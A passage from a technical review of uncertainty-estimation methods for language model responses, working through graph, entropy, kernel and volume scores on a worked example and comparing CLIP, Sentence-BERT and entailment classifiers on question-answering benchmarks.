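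When the similarities lie between 0 and 1, the whole graph is usually connected and only one eigenvalue is exactly 0. Others can still be close to 0, and each adds a fraction to the count. The eigenvalues in the main example are 0, 0.752, 0.970 and 0.970, which contribute 1, 0.248, 0.030 and 0.030, for a total of about 1.31. The Birmingham response adds roughly a quarter of a meaning, and the differences in wording among the London responses add very little.

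With cosine weights there is a much simpler way to get the same number. A matrix of cosines never has negative eigenvalues, so 1 − λₖ is never negative and the maximum in the formula has no effect. The score is then just the sum of the diagonal entries of D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), which are 1/dⱼ:

U_EigV = Σⱼ 1/dⱼ

In the example, the sum is 3/3.3 + 1/2.5 = 1.31. A response's degree is roughly the number of responses that agree with it, including itself. Three identical responses that resemble nothing else each have a degree of 3, so each adds 1/3 to the sum and together they count as one meaning.

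This score distinguishes the two questions that averaging treats as equal, but it may rank them in the wrong order. In the evenly split question every degree is 3.1, so the score is 4/3.1 = 1.29. The question with three London answers and one Birmingham answer scores slightly higher, at 1.31, although an even split suggests a less certain model.

### Which Laplacian?

Lin and colleagues use the normalised Laplacian. Their appendix confirms this, as does *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), which restates their formulas. Ao and colleagues apply the method to CLIP's text encoder, but they write the unnormalised Laplacian, L = D − W, and keep the same formula for the score.

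The two versions agree when every similarity is 0 or 1, but not when the similarities are cosines. In the example, the unnormalised Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 2.0, 3.2 and 3.2. Only the zero contributes to the score, so the score is 1, as if all four responses had the same meaning.

The problem gets worse with more responses. If m responses all have the same similarity s to each other, every eigenvalue except one, which is zero, is m × s, and the score is 1 whenever s is at least 1/m. With 20 responses, a cosine of 0.05 between every pair would give a count of one meaning. The normalised version would give 20/1.95, or about 10.3.

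Ao and colleagues may have used the normalised version in practice, since they ran the official code for the methods they compared with their own. But a score implemented from their formulas would hardly vary.

### Eccentricity

Lin and colleagues' third score uses the eigenvectors of L, each of which contains one number per response. Taking the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues gives response j a position vⱼ with k coordinates. Similar responses tend to have nearby positions. If v̄ is the average position, the score is

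U_Ecc = √( Σⱼ ‖vⱼ − v̄‖² )

The confidence in a single response is −‖vⱼ − v̄‖, where vⱼ is the response's position and v̄ is the centre of all the responses, so responses far from the centre get low confidence. Lin and colleagues introduced these positions because an entailment classifier gives similarities but no embeddings. A sentence encoder already gives every response a position.

A cutoff on the eigenvalues determines k. Lin and colleagues chose it from values between 0.4 and 0.9, using questions set aside for the purpose. In the example, a cutoff of 0.8 keeps two eigenvectors. The London responses are then each 0.29 from the centre and the Birmingham response is 0.87 away, which gives a score of 1.00. A cutoff of 0.7 keeps only one eigenvector, and the score falls to 0.06.

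The jump is a general feature of the formula. Each of the k eigenvectors has length 1, so the squared coordinates add up to k. Measuring positions from the centre reduces this total by almost exactly 1 when the degrees are similar. The score is therefore close to √(k − 1) and depends almost entirely on k, the number of eigenvalues below the cutoff. The distances of individual responses from the centre are more informative, since Birmingham still stands out in them as the odd one out.

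### Grouping the responses and taking the entropy

An encoder can also replace the entailment classifier in semantic entropy. We put two responses in the same group if their cosine exceeds a threshold, then compute the entropy of the group sizes. A threshold of 0.7 puts the London responses in one group and the Birmingham response in another, so

−0.75 log 0.75 − 0.25 log 0.25 = 0.56

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The evenly split question gets 0.69, so this score ranks it as more uncertain.

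Any threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 would give a score of 0.56. A threshold above 0.9 puts each response in its own group, which gives 1.39, and one below 0.5 puts them all together, which gives 0. The score therefore depends heavily on a threshold that may not suit another encoder. Four responses can also produce only five scores (0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 and 1.39), so many questions will tie.

Cosine similarity isn't transitive. If A and B have a cosine of 0.8, and so do B and C, the cosine of A and C can be as low as 0.28. Suppose the cosine of A and C is 0.6, and the method adds a new response to a group only if its cosine with the group's first member is at least 0.7. The responses then form two groups if they arrive in the order A, B, C, but only one if B comes first.

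*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) uses a clustering method called K-medoids instead of a pairwise threshold. K-medoids builds each group around one of the responses, called the medoid. The procedure tries different numbers of groups, rejects any grouping in which the average distance from some group's members to its medoid exceeds a limit, and favours groups that are compact and far apart. The paper tunes this limit between 0.10 and 0.50. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.45, so the London group has an average distance of 0.30. A limit of 0.25 would rule it out, but a limit of 0.35 would not.

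As the paper describes it, the procedure uses a single group only if all the embeddings are practically identical. Otherwise it starts from two groups, so four paraphrases of one answer would still score above zero.

Raveendran and colleagues also weight each response by the probability the language model gave it, as the original semantic entropy does. If the Birmingham response had a probability of 0.03 and each London response 0.01, the two groups would have equal weight, and the entropy would be 0.69 rather than 0.56.

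Papers use different entropy formulas. Ao and colleagues and *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* write semantic entropy as the average of −log p(c) over the groups, without weighting each group by p(c). If p(c) is the share of responses in each group, the example scores 0.84 instead of 0.56. This version can also reverse which of two questions ranks as more uncertain. A split of 19 responses to 1 scores 1.52 and a split of 10 to 10 scores 0.69, while the weighted formula gives 0.20 and 0.69.

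### Between averaging and grouping

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, point out a further limitation of grouping. Long responses often differ enough that each one forms its own group, and the entropy then has the same value however similar the groups are. Their alternative uses the similarities directly:

U = −(1/m) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)/s)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of response i and s is a scale factor. The inner sum includes response i itself. With s = 1, the example scores −2.18. The formula also works with word overlap or an entailment classifier's scores in place of cosines.

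The scale factor s determines how much distant responses matter. When s is large, the formula ranks questions almost exactly as the average cosine does. When s is small, only responses very close to a given response add to its inner sum, so one strange response has less effect on the total. Nguyen and colleagues also show that discrete semantic entropy is a special case. If we replace the exponential with 1/m for two responses in the same group and 0 for any other pair, the inner sum becomes the group's share of the responses, and the formula gives 0.56 for the example.

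### Kernel methods

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, keep the idea of entropy but do without separate groups. They observe that semantic entropy treats "apple" as no closer to "granny smith" than to "house", because three different groups are simply different. Their method takes the von Neumann entropy of a similarity matrix, a measure from quantum physics:

VNE(K) = −Σₖ μₖ log μₖ

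where μₖ are the eigenvalues of the matrix K. This is the ordinary entropy formula with eigenvalues in place of probabilities. The eigenvalues must therefore add up to 1, and none can be negative. A similarity function that never produces negative eigenvalues, whatever texts it compares, is a valid kernel.

Cosine similarity meets this condition. Dividing W by 4 makes its eigenvalues add up to 1. They are 0.787, 0.163, 0.025 and 0.025, which gives a von Neumann entropy of 0.67. If the London responses had cosines of 1 with each other and 0 with the Birmingham response, the eigenvalues would be 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the entropy would be 0.56, the same as for grouping. Nikitin and colleagues prove more generally that a suitable kernel reproduces semantic entropy for any set of groups.

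Altering the cosines can break the condition. Suppose we replace every cosine above 0.7 with 1 and every other cosine with 0. If A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C, the resulting matrix has an eigenvalue of −0.41, which has no logarithm. Raw entailment scores can also produce negative eigenvalues.

Nikitin and colleagues solve this for entailment scores by building a graph and deriving a kernel from it. For each pair of responses, the classifier judges entailment in both directions. Each direction adds 1 to the weight of the link for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. They then compute the unnormalised Laplacian, which is the right one here, and the heat kernel

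K = e^(−tL)

"Kernel Language Entropy" estimates uncertainty from a heat kernel K, computed on a graph that links m responses by similarity. Each entry of K is the amount of heat that would reach one response if we heated another and let the heat flow along the links for a time t. The paper rescales K so that its diagonal entries are all 1/m, then takes its von Neumann entropy. At t = 0 no heat has moved, so every response counts as distinct and the entropy is log m. After a long time, heat is spread evenly across a connected graph and the entropy approaches 0. To choose t, the paper adds links to artificial graphs and avoids values of t for which the entropy drops to zero too soon.

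Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, replaced the entailment classifier in this method with a sentence encoder. The weight of a link is

wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

which equals exp(−(1 − cos)/σ²) for embeddings of length 1. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly the weight falls as the embeddings move apart, and they tried values from 0.1 to 0.7.

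At a bandwidth of 0.7, a cosine of 0.9 becomes a weight of 0.82, and the example scores 1.32. At 0.1, the same cosine becomes a weight of 0.00005, so the paraphrases count as unrelated and the score is 1.39, the maximum for four responses. A bandwidth this narrow makes sense only if the encoder gives paraphrases a cosine of about 0.99 or more. That may happen here, because Sankalpana and colleagues put the question in front of every response, so the texts share many words.

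They kept Nikitin and colleagues' value of t = 0.3 so that only the source of the similarities would change. But entailment weights go up to 2 and the new weights only up to 1, and halving every weight has the same effect as halving t. Ten identical responses would score 0.15 with weights of 2 and 1.30 with weights of 1, out of a maximum of 2.30. A minimum above zero doesn't matter for ranking questions with the same number of responses, but the scores would be misleading as absolute amounts of uncertainty.

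The graph is unnecessary when embeddings are available. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) apply a kernel to the embeddings and compute the von Neumann entropy from the result. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) does the same with the kernel exp(−γ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖²) and γ = 1, and notes that Walha and colleagues used γ = 100 in one of their experiments. In the example, the entropy is 0.84 with γ = 1 and 1.39 with γ = 100.

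Walha and colleagues also use this entropy to separate two causes of disagreement. "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could be about teams or players, so even a well-informed model may give different answers. They generate several clarified versions of the question and sample responses to each. Then

entropy of all responses = average entropy within each version + remainder

They attribute the average to the model's lack of knowledge and the remainder to the ambiguity of the question. Suppose the model always names the same team for one version of the question and the same player for the other, and the two answers have a cosine similarity of 0. With equal numbers of responses to each version, the total is 0.69 and the average is 0, so all the uncertainty comes from the question's ambiguity. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* cautions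 that the result depends on how the clarifications are generated, and that entropy estimates from few responses are biased.

### Measuring the volume

Two methods from 2025 measure how much space the embeddings span. Two vectors of length 1 form the sides of a parallelogram, which has a small area if they point in nearly the same direction. More vectors form a higher-dimensional version, a parallelepiped. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, use the logarithm of its squared volume:

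U = log det(VᵀV + εI)

The columns of V are the embeddings, scaled to length 1, so VᵀV is the matrix of their cosines. The constant ε = 10⁻¹⁰ keeps the determinant from being zero when two embeddings are the same. In the example, the determinant is 0.0205 and the score is −3.89.

A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so a single tiny eigenvalue can dominate it. Suppose two responses are identical and the other two are unrelated to them and to each other. The model has given three different answers, but the score is −22.3, which indicates far more certainty than in the main example. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by first reducing the embeddings to fewer dimensions, which works as long as there are enough distinct responses to span those dimensions.

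Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, first look for a few extreme points, called archetypes, whose weighted averages can approximate all the responses. The score is based on the volume of the shape with these points as corners:

U = (1/d) log(volume + ε)

where d is the number of dimensions of the shape. If the four responses in the example are the archetypes, they form a three-dimensional pyramid with a volume of 0.028, and the score is −1.19.

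Phillips and colleagues prove that the log of the volume is an upper limit on the entropy of any distribution inside the shape the responses span. Only a uniform distribution reaches this limit, and responses usually cluster, so their entropy is usually lower. Nineteen responses at one corner and one at another can span the same shape as ten at each, so the volume depends on how far apart the answers are but not on how often the model gives each one.

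They also object that a parallelepiped is too large. A parallelepiped built on the edges of a pyramid has six times the pyramid's volume in three dimensions and about 3.6 million times in ten. However, this factor is the same for every question with the same number of dimensions, so it adds a constant to the logarithm of the volume and can't change how those questions rank.

### What each method needs

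For each method, the table gives the score for the four responses, the information it needs about the language model, and its requirements for the similarity backbone.

| Method | Score | Needed from the language model | Needed from the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus average cosine | 0.30 | Text | Consistent spacing |
| Degree | 0.225 | Text | Consistent spacing |
| Eigenvalues | 1.31 | Text | Meaningful values from 0 to 1 |
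| Eccentricity, cutoff 0.8 | 1.00 | Text | Meaningful values from 0 to 1 |
| Threshold of 0.7, then entropy | 0.56 | Text | A ranking and a suitable threshold |
| Nguyen and colleagues, s = 1 | −2.18 | Text | A meaningful scale |
| Von Neumann entropy of cosines | 0.67 | Text | A valid kernel and a meaningful scale |
| Heat kernel, σ = 0.7 | 1.32 | Text | A meaningful scale |
| Semantic Volume | −3.89 | Text | A valid kernel and a meaningful scale |
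| Geometric Volume | −1.19 | Text | Embeddings with meaningful distances |

Several of these methods have versions that also use token probabilities. These versions include the weighted form of semantic entropy, which Raveendran and colleagues use, a weighted form of Nguyen and colleagues' score, and the version of Kernel Language Entropy that adds a semantic entropy kernel to the heat kernel. According to Phillips and colleagues, *Semantic Density* (2024), which scores individual responses by their position in an embedding space, also needs token probabilities. INSIDE uses a determinant much as Semantic Volume does, but computes it from the language model's internal vectors, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

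Grouping with a threshold requires the least from the encoder. Another encoder that ranks all pairs in the same order will produce the same groups at some threshold, even if its cosines are very different. An average also requires consistent spacing between scores, since a gain of 0.1 in one pair cancels a loss of 0.1 in another. Moving every cosine halfway towards 1 is harmless because it halves every difference.

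The eigenvalue score is sensitive even to that change. A third question, whose four responses all have a cosine of 0.69 with each other, scores 1.303, slightly below the main example's 1.309. After every cosine moves halfway towards 1, the third question scores 1.132 and the main example 1.130, so the order reverses. The score also stops working as a count of meanings when an encoder places its embeddings close together. If unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.95, four unrelated answers count as 1.04 meanings.

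Negative cosines cause a different problem, because Lin and colleagues' formulas assume similarities between 0 and 1. Two opposite embeddings would each have a degree of 1 − 1 = 0, so computing the normalised Laplacian would require dividing by zero. Replacing each cosine with (1 + cos)/2 avoids this and still gives a valid kernel, but it moves every similarity halfway towards 1, which is the change that reversed the order of the two questions above. Setting negative cosines to 0 leaves the other values unchanged, but the resulting matrix may no longer be a valid kernel.

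## Does CLIP's text encoder estimate uncertainty better than Sentence-BERT?

CLIP's text encoder estimated uncertainty slightly better than Sentence-BERT in what seems to be the only published test of the two on this task. Ao and colleagues tested both on one dataset with one language model, and CLIP scored 0.60 points higher on AUARC and 0.17 points higher on AUROC. Their method has a larger lead over an entailment classifier, but part of that lead comes from a step they didn't try with Sentence-BERT.

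### From two embeddings to a link in the graph

Ao and colleagues encode each response with the text encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32, which gives an embedding of 512 numbers. For each pair of responses, they multiply the two embeddings position by position and keep all 512 products. For example, the two-number embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) give the products (0.48, 0.48). When the embeddings have length 1, the products add up to the cosine, here 0.96. The list of products holds more detail than the cosine. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) also have a cosine of 0.96, but their products are (0.96, 0).

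Principal component analysis (PCA) then shortens each list from 512 numbers to 64. It subtracts the average list, finds the directions along which the lists differ most, and records each list's position along them. For example, if one pair of responses has the products (0.5, 0.4) and another has (0.5, 0.1), the average is (0.5, 0.25). The pairs differ only in the second product, so PCA can describe each pair with one number, 0.15 for the first and −0.15 for the second. The original products add up to the pairs' cosines, 0.9 and 0.6, but the new numbers no longer add up to those cosines.

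The degree, eigenvalue and eccentricity scores depend on a graph in which the link between each pair of responses has a single weight. The paper says only that this weight comes from "projecting the similarity vector", which isn't enough detail to reproduce the step exactly.

### Gains over the entailment classifier

The main experiments used 9,960 questions from TriviaQA, 7,983 from CoQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. LLaMA-13B, OPT-13B and GPT-3.5 each gave 20 responses per question. The comparison method computes the same graph scores from a DeBERTa entailment classifier's probabilities. The table shows the best of the three graph scores for each method and the AUROC of simple word overlap (the average Rouge-L between responses).

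| Questions and language model | AUARC, entailment | AUARC, CLIP | AUROC, entailment | AUROC, CLIP | AUROC, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA | 80.71 | 81.55 | 84.52 | 85.63 | 77.63 |
| TriviaQA, OPT | 49.00 | 50.08 | 83.91 | 85.82 | 76.48 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 | 92.32 | 93.18 | 83.40 | 82.27 | 81.13 |
| CoQA, LLaMA | 79.54 | 81.92 | 77.95 | 78.78 | 75.72 |
| CoQA, OPT | 71.96 | 73.18 | 75.85 | 77.19 | 76.40 |
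| CoQA, GPT-3.5 | 84.34 | 87.34 | 78.76 | 80.40 | 68.70 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA | 34.26 | 36.80 | 74.44 | 76.08 | 76.72 |
| Natural Questions, OPT | 17.49 | 18.34 | 76.02 | 77.25 | 73.90 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 62.42 | 65.04 | 81.31 | 80.01 | 71.65 |

CLIP has the highest AUARC in all nine rows. Its average lead over entailment is between 1.6 and 1.9 points, depending on the graph score. One of the nine wins is effectively a tie, because CLIP scores 73.18 for OPT on CoQA and word overlap scores 73.15.

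The AUROC results are more mixed. CLIP loses to entailment for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and to word overlap for LLaMA on Natural Questions. Two of CLIP's three losses are with GPT-3.5, the most accurate of the three language models on every dataset.

In both cases CLIP has the better AUARC and the worse AUROC. A wrong answer lowers AUARC most when it is ranked among the most certain, because it then reduces the accuracy of nearly every set of answers kept. AUROC depends only on how many right answers each wrong one outranks. CLIP therefore probably ranked fewer errors among the most certain answers than Sentence-BERT did, but ordered the rest less well. That would suit someone who plans to keep only a small share of the answers.

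These figures depend on how the researchers marked responses as correct. The table uses Rouge-L, but Ao and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 mark the responses from LLaMA and OPT. CLIP again had the highest AUARC in all six combinations, 0.8 to 2.5 points above entailment. The researchers left out GPT-3.5's own responses because their accuracy was above 95% under this marking, although it was 40% on Natural Questions under Rouge-L. Both cases in which CLIP scored lower than entailment involved GPT-3.5's responses, so the second marking didn't recheck them.

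### How much of the gain comes from PCA?

The paper reports CLIP's eccentricity score on CoQA with and without PCA. The first row is the eccentricity score for entailment, taken from the main results.

| Similarity scores | AUARC, LLaMA | AUARC, OPT | AUARC, GPT-3.5 | AUROC, LLaMA | AUROC, OPT | AUROC, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 78.92 | 70.96 | 83.94 | 77.26 | 74.81 | 77.39 |
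| CLIP, all 512 numbers | 80.17 | 71.04 | 84.23 | 77.28 | 74.92 | 77.45 |
| CLIP, 128 after PCA | 80.54 | 71.12 | 86.89 | 78.25 | 76.75 | 78.52 |
| CLIP, 64 after PCA | 80.83 | 71.36 | 87.34 | 78.40 | 76.70 | 80.04 |

Without PCA, CLIP's AUROC is at most 0.11 points above entailment's, so almost all of the AUROC gain on CoQA comes from PCA. Removing PCA leaves about two thirds of CLIP's AUARC lead for LLaMA, but less than a tenth for GPT-3.5.

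On TriviaQA with LLaMA, PCA accounts for about half of CLIP's gain over entailment. When GPT-3.5 marked the responses, the AUARC for eccentricity was 83.64 with entailment, 84.32 with unreduced CLIP and 84.95 with CLIP after PCA.

Ao and colleagues chose 64 dimensions because that setting did best in the CoQA test, then included the same CoQA results in their main comparison. This makes the CoQA gains somewhat optimistic, but the results on the other two datasets don't have this problem.

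PCA might help because subtracting the average removes the similarity that all pairs share. If so, it should also help other encoders, especially those that give unrelated texts high cosine similarities, as plain BERT does. The study applied PCA only to CLIP, so we can't tell from it whether CLIP would still outperform the other encoders if they used PCA too.

### CLIP against Sentence-BERT, BERT and DeBERTa

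To compare encoders directly, Ao and colleagues used LLaMA's responses to TriviaQA, the eccentricity score and no dimension reduction. GPT-3.5 marked the responses.

| Encoder | AUARC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.32 | 87.19 |
| Sentence-BERT | 83.72 | 87.02 |
| DeBERTa | 83.62 | 86.53 |
| BERT | 83.78 | 86.24 |

The encoders' scores differ by at most 0.70 points of AUARC and 0.95 points of AUROC. The paper gives no error bars, but by a standard approximation, an AUROC near 87 has a sampling error of about 0.4 points for this many questions. The error of a difference between two encoders can be smaller because both process the same responses, but their scores would have to be almost perfectly correlated for a lead of 0.17 points to be statistically significant. CLIP's AUROC lead over plain BERT is more likely to be real.

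The choice of graph score matters as much as the encoder. With the entailment classifier on the same responses, switching from eccentricity to degree raises AUARC from 83.64 to 84.61, above the score for unreduced CLIP, but lowers AUROC from 86.43 to 84.21. Eccentricity is also risky for comparing encoders, because it depends on an eigenvalue cutoff, and a cutoff that suits one encoder may not suit another.

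The DeBERTa figures in the table are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for features taken from the entailment classifier, so this is probably a DeBERTa model trained on entailment and not a plain language model. The paper cites only the 2019 article for Sentence-BERT, so the result may not apply to the newer models that go by that name.

### Are contrastive features the reason?

Ao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's contrastive features are superior to those of ordinary language models. CLIP is the only encoder in their comparison that was clearly trained with a contrastive loss, since the original Sentence-BERT was trained mainly through a classifier. But CLIP also differs from the others in size, training text and architecture, and any of these could explain a half-point gap.

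A fairer test would change only the training. *HalluGuard* (2026), a hallucination detector that includes a sentence encoder, comes close. Its ablation compares BERT with SimCSE, which is BERT after contrastive training, across five language models and three datasets. SimCSE had a higher AUROC in all 15 combinations, by 0.66 to 1.18 points. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on RAGTruth, for example, SimCSE scored 82.10 and BERT scored 81.44. The consistency suggests that contrastive training helps, but only by about a point.

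Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that the kind of contrastive training matters more. They sampled ten responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B and had another language model mark each one right or wrong. Two right responses to the same question formed a positive pair. They trained sentence-t5-large, an existing sentence encoder, to give a positive pair a cosine similarity at least 0.2 higher than that of a right response and a negative. The table shows the average AUROC over 18 combinations of language models and datasets, none of which they used in training.

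| Further training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.679 |
| Positive pairs only | 0.650 |
| Negatives from other questions | 0.705 |
| Wrong responses to the same question as negatives | 0.759 |

Training on positive pairs alone made the encoder worse, presumably because nothing stopped the embeddings of different answers from moving closer together. Adding negatives from other questions helped a little. Adding wrong responses to the same question helped much more, because they are hard negatives that often differ from a right response only in the answer.

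CLIP's negatives are more like responses to other questions, because most captions in a batch describe unrelated pictures. If contrastive training were the main source of good uncertainty estimates, CLIP's version would be a poor choice.

Hoche and colleagues also gave six sentence encoders the same training, with wrong responses as negatives. Their average AUROCs all fell between 0.750 and 0.759, and all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 0.756. The choice of encoder mattered far less than the choice of negatives, though CLIP wasn't one of the six.

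Ao and colleagues also doubted the entailment classifier's output probabilities, so they tried replacing them with the classifier's internal features. In 12 comparisons on TriviaQA, scores improved in eight and got worse in four, with a median change of less than 0.05 points. One AUARC score for OPT rose by 1.20, but no score for LLaMA changed by more than 0.10. The output probabilities therefore don't seem to be what limits the entailment method.

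### Why plain BERT comes so close

CLIP beats both Sentence-BERT and plain BERT in AUROC and AUARC. BERT is less than a point behind Sentence-BERT in AUROC and slightly ahead in AUARC. These results are very different from the models' semantic textual similarity (STS) scores, where Sentence-BERT is far ahead of BERT and CLIP is in between.

The likely reason is that the task is easier than STS, though Ao and colleagues didn't test this. TriviaQA answers are often only a few words long. When a language model's uncertainty is low, many of its 20 responses may be the same string, and any encoder gives identical strings a cosine of 1. Suppose 18 of 20 responses to one question are "Paris", while the responses to another name 12 different cities. Even an encoder that gives any two different city names a cosine of 0.95 would usually rank the second question as more uncertain.

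AUROC depends only on this ranking. Plain BERT's embeddings are crowded together, but that doesn't necessarily change the ranking. STS also uses a ranking, but its pairs are full sentences with many degrees of similarity, so BERT's weaknesses matter more there.

As a rough check, word overlap reached an AUARC of 80.32 on the same responses. Rejecting answers at random would give 61.18 and a perfect ranking would give 87.03, so word overlap gets 74% of the way from random to perfect. BERT and Sentence-BERT get 87% of the way, and CLIP gets 90%. Matching words alone therefore achieves much of the encoders' gain over random rejection, though the encoders clearly improve on it.

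Testing on short answers also hides some of CLIP's weaknesses. Short answers fit easily within its length limit, and they contain little of the fine-grained linguistic structure that, according to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), CLIP's training neglects. A lead for CLIP on TriviaQA is therefore weak evidence that it would also do better on paragraph-length answers, where word order and detail matter more.

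### A fact-checking test in which Sentence-BERT did better

The two encoders were also compared in a 2023 competition on detecting false news. Each item paired a claim and its image with a source document and its image, and the system had to choose one of five labels, such as "refute". The baseline system used Sentence-BERT to compute the cosine similarity of the two texts and the image network ResNet50 to compute the similarity of the images, then combined them with a classifier. In *INO at Factify 2*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) replaced only the text encoder and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

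| Text encoder | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.6664 |
| SimCSE | 0.6442 |
| RoBERTa | 0.6424 |
| CLIP | 0.6404 |

CLIP came last, 0.026 below Sentence-BERT. With about 7,500 validation items, that gap is probably too large to be due to chance. SimCSE barely beat RoBERTa, which had no contrastive training, so this test gives little support to the idea that contrastive features are generally better.

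The task differs from comparing responses. A claim is usually much shorter than the document that supports or refutes it, and CLIP can't process the end of a long document. But the result shows that CLIP's lead on TriviaQA doesn't carry over to every comparison of two texts.

CLIP became useful when Zhang and colleagues stopped relying on its cosine and instead passed the CLIP embeddings of both texts to a small network trained on labelled examples. They added the network's prediction to their system, which also used Sentence-BERT and word overlap. The full system scored 0.8078. Removing CLIP lowered this to 0.7911, and removing Sentence-BERT lowered it to 0.7926. With this training, the two encoders contributed about equally. But most uncertainty methods compare embeddings without such training, so they can't use information that the cosine misses.

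### Newer encoders and language models

Later studies have compared other encoders, but there seems to be no replication that includes CLIP. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) compared four encoders, and the small all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had a higher AUROC than the other three, which included all-mpnet-base-v2 and the larger gte-large-en-v1.5. This test also used TriviaQA and a single language model, Llama-2-13b-chat. It may favour MiniLM, because the researchers also used MiniLM to grade the answers, counting an answer as correct if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the reference answer.

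Large encoders also tend to perform alike. When Li and colleagues used Semantic Volume to detect ambiguous questions, two encoders with about 7 billion parameters differed by less than a point in both accuracy and F1. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) tried three current encoders on responses from Claude and Qwen3 and found that AUROC differed by at most 1.5 points. However, its encoder only helps to find phrases that express doubt and doesn't compare responses with each other.

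CLIP's lead over entailment doesn't extend to sentence encoders in general. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) applied Nguyen and colleagues' uncertainty score to questions about images. For the language model Qwen2.5-VL, the score had an AUROC of 0.651 with cosine similarities from the sentence encoder MiniLM and 0.744 with a DeBERTa entailment classifier. For Gemma 3, the figures were 0.614 and 0.700.

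Encoders that handle several media have a clearer advantage when the question includes pictures or sound. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, Nguyen Gia La and Ong (2026) used E5-Omni, which places text, images, audio and video in one embedding space. They sampled six answers per question from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and from an open model, MiniCPM-o 4.5. For each step of a model's written reasoning, they found the most similar picture or recording in the question, then averaged the similarities over the steps. A text-only encoder such as Sentence-BERT can't make this comparison.

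Combined with measures of how well the reasoning steps fit together, this gave small gains over counting how many answers agree. The gains were consistent for Gemini but mixed for MiniCPM-o, and a second encoder gave similar results. Ghinassi and colleagues also tried a simpler score based only on how spread out the answers' embeddings are, which is closer to what Ao and colleagues do with CLIP. It helped with questions about audio, where methods based on agreement failed, but did no better than chance on questions that combined sound and images.

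## Do sentence encoders work better than entailment classifiers or word overlap?

Sentence encoders and entailment classifiers do about equally well on short factual answers, and word overlap often does nearly as well. Most studies that found an encoder better also changed the uncertainty formula or tuned settings on questions with known answers, so the improvement may not come from the encoder. In the few tests that changed only the similarity measure and didn't tune it, encoders tied or lost more often than they won.

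### Is two-way entailment too strict?

Grewal and colleagues argue for encoders because DeBERTa's two-way entailment test separates some paraphrases, such as the two sentences about mitochondria. If the classifier often separates responses that agree, semantic entropy will be too high for many correct answers. They tested this by sampling five responses per question from three small language models at a temperature of 0.5. One minus the average Sentence-BERT cosine similarity matched or beat semantic entropy on AUROC in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

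They also compared the two methods on NQ Open, a version of Natural Questions, using a single cutoff for each method. They chose the cutoff with the largest gap between the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted.

| Language model | Right answers accepted, cosine | Right answers accepted, semantic entropy | Wrong answers accepted, cosine | Wrong answers accepted, semantic entropy |
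|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.777 | 0.654 | 0.261 | 0.166 |
| Phi 3.5 | 0.757 | 0.667 | 0.220 | 0.174 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.735 | 0.557 | 0.329 | 0.226 |

Suppose Llama gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. The cosine method would accept 388 right answers and 130 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers would be right. Semantic entropy would accept 327 right answers and 83 wrong ones, so 80% would be right. Someone who mainly wants to avoid errors might prefer semantic entropy at these cutoffs.

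Grewal and colleagues found that semantic entropy accepted fewer right answers, and they conclude that it overestimates uncertainty. But a user can accept more right answers by loosening the cutoff, which also lets in more wrong ones. AUROC is better evidence because it covers every cutoff. Even so, the experiment replaced both the classifier and the formula, so we can't tell which change helped.

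Grewal and colleagues marked responses using the same Rouge-L cutoff of 0.3 as Kuhn and colleagues, which adds some doubt. If the reference is "Paris" and the response is "The capital of France is Paris", the two share one word, which is all of the reference but only a sixth of the response. The score is 0.29, so this rule marks a correct answer as wrong. A similarity measure that reacts to wordiness could score better because of such mistakes.

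Semantic entropy also has an error in the opposite direction. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that ten responses often miss meanings that the model would produce in a longer run, which makes the discrete version of semantic entropy too low. They borrow a correction from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed:

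estimated number of meanings = kn / (n − f₁)

Here n is the number of responses, k is the number of meanings observed, and f₁ is the number of meanings that appear only once. Ten responses with four meanings, two of which appear once, give an estimate of 40/8 = 5.

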